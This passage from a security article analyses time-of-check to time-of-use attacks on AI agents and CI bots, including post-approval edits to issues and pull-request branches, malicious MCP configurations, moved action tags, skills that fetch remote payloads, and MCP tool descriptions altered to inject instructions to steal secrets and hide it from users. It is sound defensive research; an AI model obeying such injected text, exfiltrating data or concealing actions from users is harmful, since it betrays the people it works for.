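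Anthropic's fixes addressed real attacks, and most seem to have worked for the content they covered. But the action still fetched live any content that had no specific protection, so the title remained exposed after the comment cutoff was added, and the description remained exposed after the title was fixed. The action later gained a cutoff for labels, but calculated it from information that could itself change.

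Unlike the other cases, the last one could not have been fixed by protecting another piece of text, because the filter already covered comments. The permission check and the cutoff both worked, but they used different events. The action needs to keep track of the approved event throughout the run, so that the event that passes the permission check also determines what the agent may read. Jha recommends using a fixed event identifier from the webhook payload if GitHub provides one, and keeping the payload's copy of any content it contains.

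If the action has to read the live history, it could at least require the event to come from the account that passed the permission check. This stopped the attack in CodeAnt's test. But if the maintainer removed and reapplied the label while the first run was waiting, both events would have the same account and label name, so the first run could still use the later time and include comments posted between the two events.

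CodeAnt also suggests that the action should ignore events that occurred after GitHub delivered the webhook payload or after the job received it. Delivery time is the safer cutoff where it is available, because a job may wait in a queue before it starts, and a cutoff based on when the job received the event could admit changes made during that wait.

When several events could match, CodeAnt recommends stopping the run. The first comment cutoff instead let every comment through when it had no trigger time. Stopping would interrupt some legitimate work, and a maintainer might have to restart the agent. But the maintainer would notice a stopped run, whereas a run with a missing or incorrect cutoff looks normal.

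## Pull-request branches that move after approval

An attacker can edit code as well as text after it has been checked. A maintainer who approves a pull request for testing usually identifies it by number, and the pull request follows a branch on the contributor's fork. The contributor can add commits to that branch at any time, so a job that starts after the approval may download code the maintainer has never seen.

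The best-documented cases involve bots that copy, test or deploy code without an LLM. No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an LLM agent checking out a branch that an attacker had moved after approval. The bot cases are still a good guide to the risk, because an agent that starts work when a maintainer comments on a pull request must also work out which commit the maintainer meant.

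### How a branch name comes to point at a new commit

Suppose a maintainer reads a pull request whose newest commit is A, then posts a comment that starts a job. The contributor then pushes (uploads) commit B to the fork, and GitHub moves the branch name from A to B. When the job fetches the newest commit, it gets B. Afterwards the contributor can force-push, which replaces the branch's recent history, so that the name points to A again and the page shows the code the maintainer read.

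Commit A never changed, so its hash would have retrieved the right code throughout, but the job did not have that hash. GitHub's webhook payload for a comment on a pull request contains the pull request's number but not its newest commit, so a program that responds to the comment has to look up the commit afterwards. (The payload for a formal review does identify a commit.) This later lookup makes branches harder to protect than issue descriptions, because the payload for an issue includes a copy of the text.

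In *Who's SHA is it Anyway*, Khan, who also reported the Copilot flaw under the name adnanthekhan, described this flaw in Google Cloud Build, a service that builds and tests software. Google required a maintainer's comment before the service would build an outsider's pull request, but the service fetched the newest commit only after the comment. Google has since mitigated this. Khan found a similar weakness in Dependabot's own repository, where maintainers started a workflow by hand and gave it a pull request number. They had used it on outsiders' pull requests before, so the risk was practical.

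### NVIDIA's copy-pr-bot

According to NVIDIA, its *copy-pr-bot* helps ensure that maintainers vet contributions before workflows run on them, so the bot was itself a security control. Proulx came across it in spring 2025 while reporting a different problem in NVIDIA's CUDA Quantum project.

A maintainer would read a pull request and post `/ok to test`. The bot checked that the comment came from a maintainer, then copied the newest commit from the fork to a new branch inside NVIDIA's repository, with a name such as `pull-request/123`. If someone had pushed to the fork after the maintainer loaded the page, the bot copied a commit that the maintainer had not reviewed.

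The permission check did keep strangers from starting the tests on their own, and the bot copied the right code as long as the contributor pushed nothing after the maintainer had read it. If the contributor did push something, the bot had no record of the approved commit to compare with the new one.

Copying the wrong commit was especially dangerous because the bot, like Copilot, could write workflow files to a branch inside the repository. A late commit could therefore give an outsider the same route to the project's secrets, unless the project had restricted those secrets separately. CUDA Quantum required approval for all external contributors, which had been enough for the first problem Proulx reported. But the bot had its own approval step and copied the code across the boundary that GitHub's restrictions protect.

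Proulx confirmed the attack in a test environment and reported it on 2 April 2025. NVIDIA said on 1 May that it had addressed the issue. Maintainers now have to add a commit hash to `/ok to test`, so approving commit A does not also approve commit B.

NVIDIA's *CI/CD*, a guide for contributors to its Megatron-Bridge project, describes an exception in which the bot starts without a comment if a verified NVIDIA contributor has cryptographically signed every commit on the branch. An unsigned commit from an outsider would make the branch ineligible. However, a signature identifies the signer and doesn't show that anyone else reviewed the code, so the exception relies on NVIDIA's contributors being trustworthy and keeping their keys safe.

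The hash would still have been necessary after GitHub's later changes. Since December 2025, outsiders have been unable to use `pull_request_target` to start a workflow from a side branch. But Megatron-Bridge's tests start when the bot pushes its copy, and for a push GitHub uses the workflow file in the pushed branch. The safer checkout step that GitHub released in June 2026 doesn't affect pull requests between branches of the same repository, so it would not apply to a fork's code after the bot had copied it.

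Red Hat found the same race in Pipelines as Code, a part of its OpenShift platform that runs automated jobs. The flaw affected only projects on GitHub, because two other hosting services, GitLab and Bitbucket, include the commit hash when they report a comment. Red Hat chose the same fix as NVIDIA and planned a strict setting under which a command without a hash starts no jobs. Red Hat's tracker entry for this work, *Feat*, lists the work as done.

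### GitHub's branch-deploy action

GitHub's branch-deploy action lets a maintainer deploy a pull request's code by commenting `.deploy`. DevOps Actions' *branch-deploy* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of such tools, puts its use at 160 repositories in May 2025. On 30 January 2025, GitHub Security Lab, the company's vulnerability research team, reported a way to bypass the approval (GHSL-2025-038).

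Unlike copy-pr-bot, this action already had several protections against late pushes. In December 2024, its developers changed their example workflows to download code by commit hash instead of branch name. With a branch name, a push at any time before the download could change which code was downloaded. On the same day, *Commit Improvements* (GrantBirki, 2024) made the action refuse to deploy if two successive requests to GitHub returned different commits.

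These protections started too late because the action looked up the hash after the maintainer's comment. If the contributor pushed B between the comment and the lookup, both requests returned B, so their results matched. The workflow then downloaded B, even though the maintainer had approved an earlier commit.

The developers had anticipated a push in this interval and made the action compare two times. Let T be the time of the maintainer's comment, a the author date stored in the commit, and p the time when GitHub received the commit. A push after the comment has p > T, so the action needed to test whether

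p ≤ T.

The check tested whether the commit's author date (a) was no later than the approval time (T), instead of testing the push time (p). The author date comes from the contributor's computer, and the contributor can set it to anything. Even with an accurate author date, a commit pushed after approval can pass the test, because developers often create commits some time before they push them (a < T < p).

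The attack worked if the project allowed deployments from forks, which was the default, and had no branch rule that required approvals. The attacker's code could then run in a job with permission to write to the repository. Reducing the job's permissions would not necessarily have contained the damage. The Lab explained that jobs started by `issue_comment` run in the context of the main branch, so attackers could tamper with that branch's cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse.

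The Lab also objected to a claim that `issue_comment` is safer than `pull_request`. A `pull_request` job runs the contributor's version of the workflow, but if the pull request comes from a fork, the job lacks the privileges needed for a deployment.

### Why dismissing approvals stopped the attack

A project's branch rules can require reviewers to approve a pull request and have GitHub dismiss their approvals when someone pushes a new commit. GitHub Security Lab found that the attack failed under these rules. If a reviewer has approved commit A, a maintainer comments `.deploy`, and the contributor then pushes commit B, GitHub dismisses the approval as soon as it receives B. The action fetches the pull request's current state, which no longer includes an approval, and does not deploy.

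The rule works where the date comparison failed because it responds to the push, and the contributor can choose the date inside B but cannot deliver B without pushing it. Dismissing the approval covers pushes that arrive before the action examines the pull request. If a push arrives later, a workflow that follows the newer examples still uses the hash that the action examined to download the commit.

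A rule that requires approvals but keeps them after a push would not give this protection, because the approval given to A would also count for B. The action also rejected the deployment for lack of test results, since GitHub attaches them to a particular commit and a new commit starts without any.

The action's documentation described these branch rules as an additional good practice, and projects could install the action without them. On 14 March 2025, the developers released version 10.4.0 with a feature called `deployment_confirmation`, which adds another confirmation before deployment. This closes the gap only if the maintainer confirms a specific commit and the action then deploys that commit. Otherwise, the contributor could push again after the second confirmation.

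### A Jupyter check that did not run

The Jupyter Notebook project tests its interface against stored screenshots, which maintainers could update by commenting "please update snapshots" on a pull request. The comment started a workflow that fetched and ran the pull request's code with a token that could write to the repository and to pull requests. Proulx warns that an attacker could have used the token to merge code into the default branch.

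In June 2024, GitHub Security Lab (2024) had already found a related problem in JupyterLab, another program from the same family. Some of its workflow jobs checked out and ran code from a pull request when an outsider commented on it. The Lab traced the problem to a template repository, and it affected several other repositories. The notebook's developers added a check against late pushes that year.

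A maintainer approved the code shown on the page, but the job fetched the code that the branch held when the job ran. Before the fetch, a script was meant to compare the time of the comment with the time of the last push to the fork. The push time was better evidence than branch-deploy used, because GitHub itself records it. But the script looked for the push time at the top level of GitHub's response, and it was inside the entry for the fork. The script therefore found no value, failed to produce a date, and let the job continue.

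The check never protected against a late push. The only remaining safeguard was that a maintainer had to post the comment. The researcher who reported the 2024 problem had vetted the repair, and Proulx heard that people at GitHub Security Lab had validated it too. Their mistake is understandable because the script contained a sensible comparison, and an ordinary run looked the same whether or not the comparison took place. A test with a deliberately late push would have exposed the error. Anthropic's first comment cutoff also let content through when it had no trigger time, but this was intentional, whereas the Jupyter developers thought their check worked.

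Proulx's timeline dates the report to 31 July 2025, although the article elsewhere puts the discovery in August. By 5 November, the project had disabled the workflow until it could do a larger rewrite. Google had inherited the same faulty check in a Jupyter plugin and fixed it within a day of Proulx's report. Google paid no reward because the plugin's workflow had never run.

Reading the correct field would have made the check work, but not perfectly. The push time applies to the whole fork, so a recent push to an unrelated branch could have blocked a legitimate update. A push could also arrive between the comparison and the download. To avoid downloading the newly pushed code, the job would have to record the commit when it made the comparison and download that same commit.

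### Dates, push times and hashes as evidence

These cases relied on different evidence about what the maintainer had approved:

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author date | The contributor's computer | When the contributor claims to have written the commit | The contributor controls it, and the push may come much later |
| Time of the last push | GitHub | Whether the fork changed after the comment | It can change again after the job reads it |
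| Commit hash that the job looks up after approval | GitHub | Which code the job will use from then on | The branch may already have moved |
| Commit hash in the maintainer's command | The maintainer | Which code the maintainer approved | The maintainer has to give the hash of the commit they read |

Even a correct push time does not expose a push made between the maintainer's reading and the comment, because p ≤ T still holds.

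A platform's own timestamps can also be wrong. In June 2025, Proulx found that a malicious maintainer could switch off a repository's branch protection, push a commit and switch the protection back on without changing the protection's "last updated" time on GitHub. This defeated a tool that used that time as evidence that the protection had been in force. The tool came from SLSA, a project that sets standards for software supply-chain security. GitHub fixed the underlying bug by 21 July.

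CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, has a query that flags a workflow if the branch it checks out can change after a security check. The query examines workflow files, so it would not cover a bot such as copy-pr-bot if the bot's code ran elsewhere. For jobs that wait for approval to use a deployment environment, GitHub recommends checking out a specific commit by its hash instead of a branch. The branch-deploy flaw shows that this is still unsafe if the workflow obtains the hash after the approval.

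### What an agent adds

The same race can occur whether or not the program that fetches a branch contains an LLM. In April 2026, Anthropic merged *fix* (stakeswky, 2026), which changed how Claude Code Action fetches pull requests from forks. The action had been failing because it looked in the main repository for a branch that existed only on the fork. The new code fetches the pull request by its number, and the commit that number refers to can change. This would allow the same race as in copy-pr-bot, unless another step compares the fetched commit with the one the maintainer approved. The trigger cutoff that Jha describes would not make that comparison, because it filters comments by time and does not apply to commits.

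An attacker also has more ways to influence an agent than to influence a test bot, because an agent reads documentation and source code comments to understand the project and may follow instructions in them. This text has no effect on a bot that only runs the code. A late commit that changes only documentation could therefore redirect an agent, even in a workflow that never runs the fork's code. This is less reliable for the attacker than changing a script, because the model has to follow the text. The agent may also run the branch's tests or build scripts, which exposes it to both risks.

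Some files in a repository exist to direct agents. For Claude, `CLAUDE.md` gives standing instructions about the project, and `.mcp.json` lists MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. People the project trusts normally write these files, but if the agent starts in a directory that contains a fork's branch, the contributor controls the files' contents.

Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026) describes the closest documented agent case. When a privileged user called Claude on a pull request, the action checked out the contributor's branch, read its `.mcp.json` and started the servers listed there without asking for approval. Starting a server runs a command, so an attacker who put a command in that file could reach the workflow's secrets even if Claude followed no injected instructions.

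OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* lists two conditions for this attack: the attacker can open a pull request, and a privileged user or automatic trigger starts the action on it. The malicious file could be in the pull request from the beginning, without a late push, and a careful maintainer might notice it there. If the contributor added the file after the review and the action fetched the newest commit, the maintainer could not have caught it during the review.

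Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. It was initially triaged as a configuration issue, but Anthropic reopened the report, rated it medium severity, and confirmed a fix on 24 March. Tenable gives the first safe version as 1.0.78, but NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* gives 1.0.74. The fix restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` directory from the base branch. This also protects those files against a late push, because the action replaces the contributor's copies regardless of when they were pushed.

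By late April, the action also restored other files, including `CLAUDE.md` in the repository's top directory. In *fix*, mahangu (2026) pointed out that it left `CLAUDE.md` files in subdirectories untouched and proposed a change to cover them. It is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted the change. A more complete list of restored files would still not protect the rest of the branch, because an agent reviewing a pull request has to read the contributor's code, documentation and comments. Replacing those with the base versions would remove the changes it was supposed to review.

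In *Security*, a document for users of the action, Anthropic advises against checking out an untrusted branch in the main working directory before the action starts. This applies to workflows that use `pull_request_target` or `workflow_run`, an event that starts one workflow after another. If the agent needs the contributor's files, Anthropic recommends keeping the base branch in the main directory and checking out the pull request in a subdirectory. It also warns that `claude-code-base-action`, a simpler component that some projects use directly, neither checks who started the run nor restores the configuration files.

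Anthropic's example downloads the contributor's files by the commit hash in the `pull_request_target` event's payload. Comment events do not include this hash. If a maintainer's label starts the workflow, the hash identifies the newest commit at the time of labelling, so later pushes do not change what the workflow downloads.

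## Linked pages, scripts, packages and tool definitions that change after review

An attacker can leave the approved issue or pull request untouched and change something it refers to or relies on, such as a linked web page, a package or a tool that the agent loads from elsewhere.

There are three ways an agent can end up using something different from what was reviewed. The owner of a web address or version tag can replace the content behind it, so that everyone who uses that address or tag afterwards gets the new version. A server can tell requests apart and send harmless content to the reviewer but something else to the agent. Or the agent's software may store an approval under the name of a configuration entry and keep applying it after someone has changed what the entry does.

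The attacker usually has more time than in the Copilot attack. A project may review a package or tool once and use it for years, and a change at any point affects the next run.

### From an issue to an install script

Suppose an outsider opens an issue asking a project to add a spell checker for its documentation, and links to a setup guide on another website. One step in the guide is to install a package of ready-made code from a public registry. Packages can contain scripts that run automatically on installation, and ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists these scripts among the ways an agent may end up running code.

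- **10:00** The maintainer reads the issue, opens the guide and looks up the package in the registry. Everything looks harmless.
- **10:05** The maintainer assigns the issue to an agent, and the platform saves a copy of the text for it.
- **10:06** The package's publisher releases a new version with a different install script.
- **10:08** The agent reads the saved issue and opens the guide.
- **10:09** The agent installs the newest version of the package, and the new script runs.

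The maintainer saw much less of this chain than the agent used:

| Link in the chain | What the maintainer saw | What the agent received | Who could change it before the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | The full text at 10:00 | The copy saved at 10:05 | The issue's author, until 10:05 |
| Setup guide | The page at 10:00 | The page at 10:08 | The website's owner |
| Package | Its name and description in the registry | The newest version at 10:09 | The package's publisher |
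| Install script | Nothing | The script in the newest version | The package's publisher |

Bishop and Dilger's rule for path names, in which w is true for anything an untrusted person can change, gives

w(chain) = w(issue) ∨ w(guide) ∨ w(package) ∨ w(script).

After 10:05, the saved copy makes w(issue) false, but the other three terms are still true. Saving the guide as well would not have blocked the 10:06 release. If the guide had named an exact version, and the registry did not let publishers replace released versions, the install script could not have changed either. But that script could still download another file when it ran, which would add a fifth term.

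The maintainer checked the guide, so a change to it after 10:00 is a late edit in the strict sense. Nobody checked the install script, so this maintainer would have missed harmful code in it even if the publisher had added it a month earlier. Editing the script late helps the publisher only against a more careful maintainer, who would have downloaded the package at 10:00 and read the script.

The security company Snyk (2026) described a real chain of this kind involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A user asked the agent to check their email, and the agent offered to install an add-on to do it. The add-on's documentation listed another program as a requirement and linked to an installer, which was malware. The user had agreed to the add-on without seeing the installer. Snyk does not report that anything changed after a review.

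Such chains are harder to review with an agent than with a conventional build. A build normally installs packages from a list that the maintainer can inspect in advance, but an agent decides which links to follow while it works, so the pages and packages it will use may be unknown at the time of approval.

### Version tags moved to malicious code

In March 2025, an attacker replaced the code behind the version tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a GitHub action that lists the files a change affects. Actions are ready-made steps that projects add to their GitHub workflows, usually by naming a version tag that GitHub looks up at each run.

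Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed the attack. The attacker already had an access token that could write to the action's repository. They created a malicious commit disguised as the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies. They added the commit to a genuine pull request from the bot, which the project was set up to merge automatically. Finally, they moved all the existing version tags to the malicious commit.

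The project's automatic merging seems to have had a weakness similar to that of the pull-request bots, but the tags caused the damage to projects that used the action. Those projects' own workflow files didn't change, so a maintainer who reread one would have seen the same version number as before.

NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail* lists every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected on 14 and 15 March. The attacker had changed the old tags too, so staying on an old version protected a workflow only if it pinned the earlier code by its commit hash.

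The malicious code searched the running job's memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log. In public repositories with public logs, anyone could read them. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told affected organizations to look for exposed access keys, GitHub tokens, publishing tokens for the npm package registry and private encryption keys. It also added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

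According to the advisory reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the compromise affected over 23,000 repositories. That figure probably counts repositories that used the action, so fewer would have lost secrets. A repository was at risk only if its workflow ran while the tags pointed to the malicious commit. CISA advised checking runs from 12 March until noon UTC on 15 March, a wider period than the two days in NVD's record.

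The attack did not involve an LLM, but workflows that run agents depend on actions in the same way. Such a workflow may download the code with one action, list the changed files with another and then start the agent. A maintainer who approves an issue has no reason to reread these steps, and a moved tag can expose the job's secrets before the agent reads the issue.

### Skills that fetch part of their content later

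A skill is a folder that gives an agent instructions for a particular kind of task. The instructions are in ordinary language, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference files (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). The agent loads the skill when it seems relevant to a request. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products now support it, including GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor.

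Li and colleagues count the approval model among the skill format's most serious weaknesses. The user approves a skill once, and the approval persists. If the skill's instructions tell the agent to fetch something from a URL, the approval also covers whatever that URL returns months later.

Unit 42 found skills built this way on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. One of them, money-radar, was presented as a source of advice on foreign banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time the agent used the skill, the instructions required it to first download a list of about 60 products from an outside website, then use the list's commission-earning links in its recommendations.

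The publisher could therefore change the agent's advice by editing the list on the website, without changing the skill that users had installed or the copy that the marketplace could scan. In this case the harm was biased financial advice. A downloaded list could also contain a prompt injection, because the agent has to read the list to answer the question.

Attackers used the same design to distribute malware. In early 2026, some skills for Mac users sent the agent or user to a page on a public text-sharing site for a command to run. The attackers could switch to new malware by editing that page. ClawHub responded to these campaigns by scanning published skills, but in May Unit 42 found two more skills that relied on such a page. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

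Cato Networks tested whether an agent's own review would catch this. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), researcher Inga Cherny took Anthropic's published skill for making animated images and added a harmless-looking function that downloaded and ran outside code. Claude reviewed the skill's code before running it, but could not review the outside code because it had not been downloaded yet. The function then downloaded ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment.

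Anthropic answered that skills are meant to run code, and that users see a warning first and are responsible for using only skills they trust. Cato Networks (2025) agreed that running code is part of the design, but objected to how much a single approval covers. Anthropic's position is reasonable for the files in the skill, which users can read. For code that the skill downloads later, users can only judge the publisher, because the code may not exist yet when they approve the skill.

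Text in a skill also has more influence over an agent than the same text in a prompt. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 open-source agents and confirmed 104 vulnerabilities through which text in a skill could cause harm, for instance by making the agent run a command or reveal a file. Only 33 of the 104 still worked when the agents received the same text directly as a prompt. An attacker who can change an approved skill may therefore succeed with text that would have failed in a repository issue.

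Wang and colleagues also tested 633 skills from public marketplaces. About a quarter of their 2,963 test runs passed through the vulnerable parts of the agents' code, and the researchers turned 15 of those skills into complete attacks with small edits. They assumed an attacker who publishes a malicious skill and waits for people to install it, so the figures do not measure edits made after review. The results do suggest that a small edit after review could turn an ordinary skill into an attack.

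### What an agent receives through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which agents find and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a database or one for sending email. The agent's software, called the client, connects to the servers listed in a configuration file. For each server, the file contains either a command that starts a program on the user's computer or the web address of a remote server.

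When the client connects, it asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns a description of each. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that the model can receive these descriptions before it uses any tools. The descriptions are meant to explain what each tool does and when to use it, but they are text in the model's context, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in them.

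A user who approves an MCP server relies on the configuration entry, the tool descriptions and the code behind the tools. Each can change without the others.

### Cursor's approved configurations

Cursor lets a project store its MCP configuration in the repository, so everyone working on the project gets the same tools. The first time a developer opened a project with a new entry, Cursor asked for approval. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied that approval only to the entry's name.

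The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, demonstrated the flaw in this order:

1. Someone with write access to a shared repository adds an entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, reads the entry and approves it.
3. The first person changes the command but keeps the entry's name.
4. The colleague downloads the latest version of the project or reopens it, and Cursor runs the new command without asking.

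The new command ran each time the colleague opened the project, so one approval could give an attacker lasting access to a developer's computer. Such computers often contain source code and passwords for cloud services.

The attacker needed more access than in the Copilot case. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists either write permission on a branch that the victim uses or the ability to change files on the victim's computer. A stranger would first have had to get a change to the configuration merged or take over a trusted account. The change would also have appeared in the repository's history, where another developer might have noticed it. But the victim had no particular reason to look there, because Cursor had shown a prompt about the entry only once.

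Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered the approval prompt.

This fixes the flaw only for the text of the configuration entry. If the entry contains a remote server's address, the server's owner can still change its tools without changing the address, and Cursor would detect no change when it compares entries. The same applies if the entry starts a package by name and downloads the latest version each time.

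### Tool descriptions that change after approval

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) traces this weakness to MCP's use of a tool's name as its identity. The user approves a tool under one name, and the server may later return a different definition under that name. Cursor made the same mistake with configuration entries, but in MCP the server supplies the definition each time, and it never appears in the repository.

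In an example from Microsoft, a finance team builds an agent to handle invoices and connects it to an outside MCP server that checks bank details. After the team approves the server, a developer of that server changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary shown to users. The new description contains an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them with each request, supposedly to detect fraud.

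When an analyst asks an ordinary question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends the summary to the server. The analyst has permission to see the invoices and the team has approved the server, so no single action looks wrong. Microsoft presents this as an illustration and names no victim, but says attackers have used such techniques against business agents in 2026. The change can take effect unnoticed in configurations that do not require a new approval when a description changes.

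A change to one tool's description can make an agent misuse another tool. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a server that first offered a harmless tool and later changed the tool's description. According to *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), the new text manipulated the agent into using a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool to send the user's chat history to the attacker. A user who had checked the WhatsApp tool would have found nothing wrong with it.

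Security researchers call this kind of change a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several variants that comparing tool descriptions would not catch. A tool's owner can change its code without changing its description, or update a package the code depends on. In a real case from 2025 that Fogel describes, a counterfeit package called `postmark-mcp` attracted users before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing emails.

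*MCP-38* also warns of gradual changes, each too small to raise suspicion. These can get past even a client that asks for approval after every change, because a user who sees only the latest difference may accept each one and end up with a tool they would have rejected if they had seen it whole.

Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that changed tool descriptions and time-of-check to time-of-use flaws are the same problem under different names. Of the 39 papers Rashidi surveyed, two dealt with these timing flaws and four with threats to MCP, and neither group cited the other.

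### Servers that answer differently after a review

A server can also return harmless content during a review and harmful content later, without any update in between. In *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw*, Lavi (2026) reported for the security company Arnica that a Cursor agent could inspect one version of an install script and then fetch and run another. Cursor classed the issue as out of scope.

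In August 2026, Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security found an MCP server that delayed showing its harmful text. Its two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it, worked normally at first. The server counted each client's tool calls, and after the third, its tool descriptions contained instructions to look for passwords, access keys and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user.

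The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests to other people's projects. One GitHub account opened 23 of them within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the address of the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, and four pointed to a hidden script on the user's computer. The other two proposed entries in directories or lists.

A maintainer who reviewed one of the seventeen would have seen a short, ordinary-looking configuration change. One who also tried the server would have found two working tools, and might have stopped after a call or two. Saving a copy of the tool descriptions at that point would have exposed the later change to them, but only if the agent's software compared the copy with the descriptions it received later. Saving the configuration would not have exposed it, because the address in the configuration never changed.

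None of the 23 pull requests had been merged through GitHub when Pillar examined them. Maintainers or others had closed 19, and four were still open. Pillar confirmed the switch by sending the server harmless requests, but did not report that any project lost data. The campaign is therefore evidence that someone tried this method on real projects, but gives little indication of how well it works.

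The attacker had published the server's source code, including the count of three calls, so a maintainer who read it could have found the trap. Pillar found that the running server's behavior matched the published code. But users of a remote server cannot normally verify that the two match, because its owner can publish harmless code and run something else.

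## How long the gap lasts and how often it can be used

An attacker who edits an issue or a branch may have only moments to act after the approval event, unlike the owner of a package or a remote tool. In the Copilot attack, the gap was about three seconds. Researchers have timed similar gaps in agents that use office tools, web browsers and desktop computers. None of their studies estimates how often a late edit to repository content succeeds after a person has approved it.

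### Gaps between an agent's own tool calls

In August 2025, Lilienthal and Hong published TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that test whether agents rely on information that may be out of date. They started from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an existing test environment in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They removed the tasks about prompt injection, and also those with fewer than two tool calls, because a single call leaves no time between a check and a use.

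They then reviewed the reference solution for each task by hand and found that 56 of the 66 had an early call that reads something a later call assumes is unchanged. A change at the wrong moment could mislead the agent in those tasks. The study did not include an attacker who tried to make such changes, so 56 of 66 is not an attack success rate.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's main model. The first rewrites the user's request before the agent plans its work, for instance by telling the agent to confirm the current state immediately before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. They think the effect was small because the original requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

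The second defence monitors the agent for risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o first used the tool descriptions to label each ordered pair in which the first call could act as a check for the second. During a task, the monitor stops the agent before it completes a labelled pair. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences, but only 14% in the sequences the agent planned itself. It uses only information about what the tools do, whereas the researchers who labelled the cases also considered the user's request.

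The monitor does seem to have raised very few false alarms. The study reports an area under the curve (AUC), a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, of 0.62 for the reference sequences and 0.57 for the agent's own. For a detector that only answers yes or no, with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

AUC = (1 + d − f) / 2,

which puts f at about 1% in the first case and zero in the second. With only ten or eleven safe cases to test it on, this is weak evidence.

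The third defence fuses two tools into one, so that the agent makes a single call and the model does not run between the check and the use. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. But the system fuses only the pairs that the monitor identifies, and the monitor missed most of the vulnerable pairs, which keep their full gap.

### The fall from 12% to 8%

With all three defences in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of steps the agent carried out) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Even the 12% is far below the share of tasks that were vulnerable (56 of 66, or 85%) and the share for which the agent's own plans were vulnerable (55 of 66, or 83%). The defences cannot explain this difference, because 12% is the figure before they were applied. The percentages must count different things, and Lilienthal and Hong do not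 explain how they arrived at 12%.

The 12% may count only the cases that the monitor flagged. The monitor detected 14% of 55 vulnerable plans, or about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, both figures omit most of the vulnerable sequences, and the fall to 8% could partly mean that the monitor recognized fewer of them. The match may also be a coincidence. Either way, the fall from 12% to 8% is a difference of about three tasks in 66 and does not support a claim that the defences removed a third of the risk.

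### Gaps in browsers and on desktops

After a browser agent looks at a web page, the page can change while the model decides what to click or type. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases of such changes. Nine of the cases used pages that the researchers had built to change on a fixed schedule, and five used real websites, including eBay and Google Sheets.

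The cases covered three kinds of change. Something new can appear where the agent was about to click, such as a subscription offer on top of a link. A value can change while the page layout stays the same, so that an agent told to pay up to $600 for a ticket pays $700. Something can also expire, such as a one-time password.

All ten agents failed on at least one kind, and seven failed in all 14 cases. The other three withstood the layout changes because they selected a named element of the page instead of a position on the screen, so they still clicked the right element if it moved. This is like using a file descriptor instead of a path name. Neither method protects against changes to the contents, so selecting the right element did not help when the price inside it had changed.

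These results show that agents act on stale pages, but they are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. The researchers chose when the changes happened on their own pages. Two of the real-website cases only asked the agent to report a price that changes every few seconds, and an out-of-date Bitcoin price counted as a failure even though nobody was attacking.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a check that records changes to the page while the model is processing and cancels the action if it finds any. The agent, which failed in all 14 cases without the check, passed all of them with it, in ten runs each. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Just warning the model that pages can change made no measurable difference. The check can also stop the agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and the researchers do not report how often this would interrupt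 ordinary work.

The page could still change between the check and the click, an interval of about 0.13 seconds. The researchers estimated the attacker's chances of hitting it by treating the agent's thinking time as equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds. If the remaining gap lasts w seconds, and w is shorter than b − a, an attacker who has to choose the moment blindly succeeds with a probability of at most

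w / (b − a).

The researchers' agent usually took 10 to 15 seconds, a range of 5 seconds, so the formula gives a predicted success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The attack worked twice in 1,000 attempts when the page changed at a fixed time and three times in 1,000 when it changed at a random one, so the prediction was about ten times too high. The researchers note that the formula is only a rough guide because real thinking times have no firm limits and the remaining gap varies.

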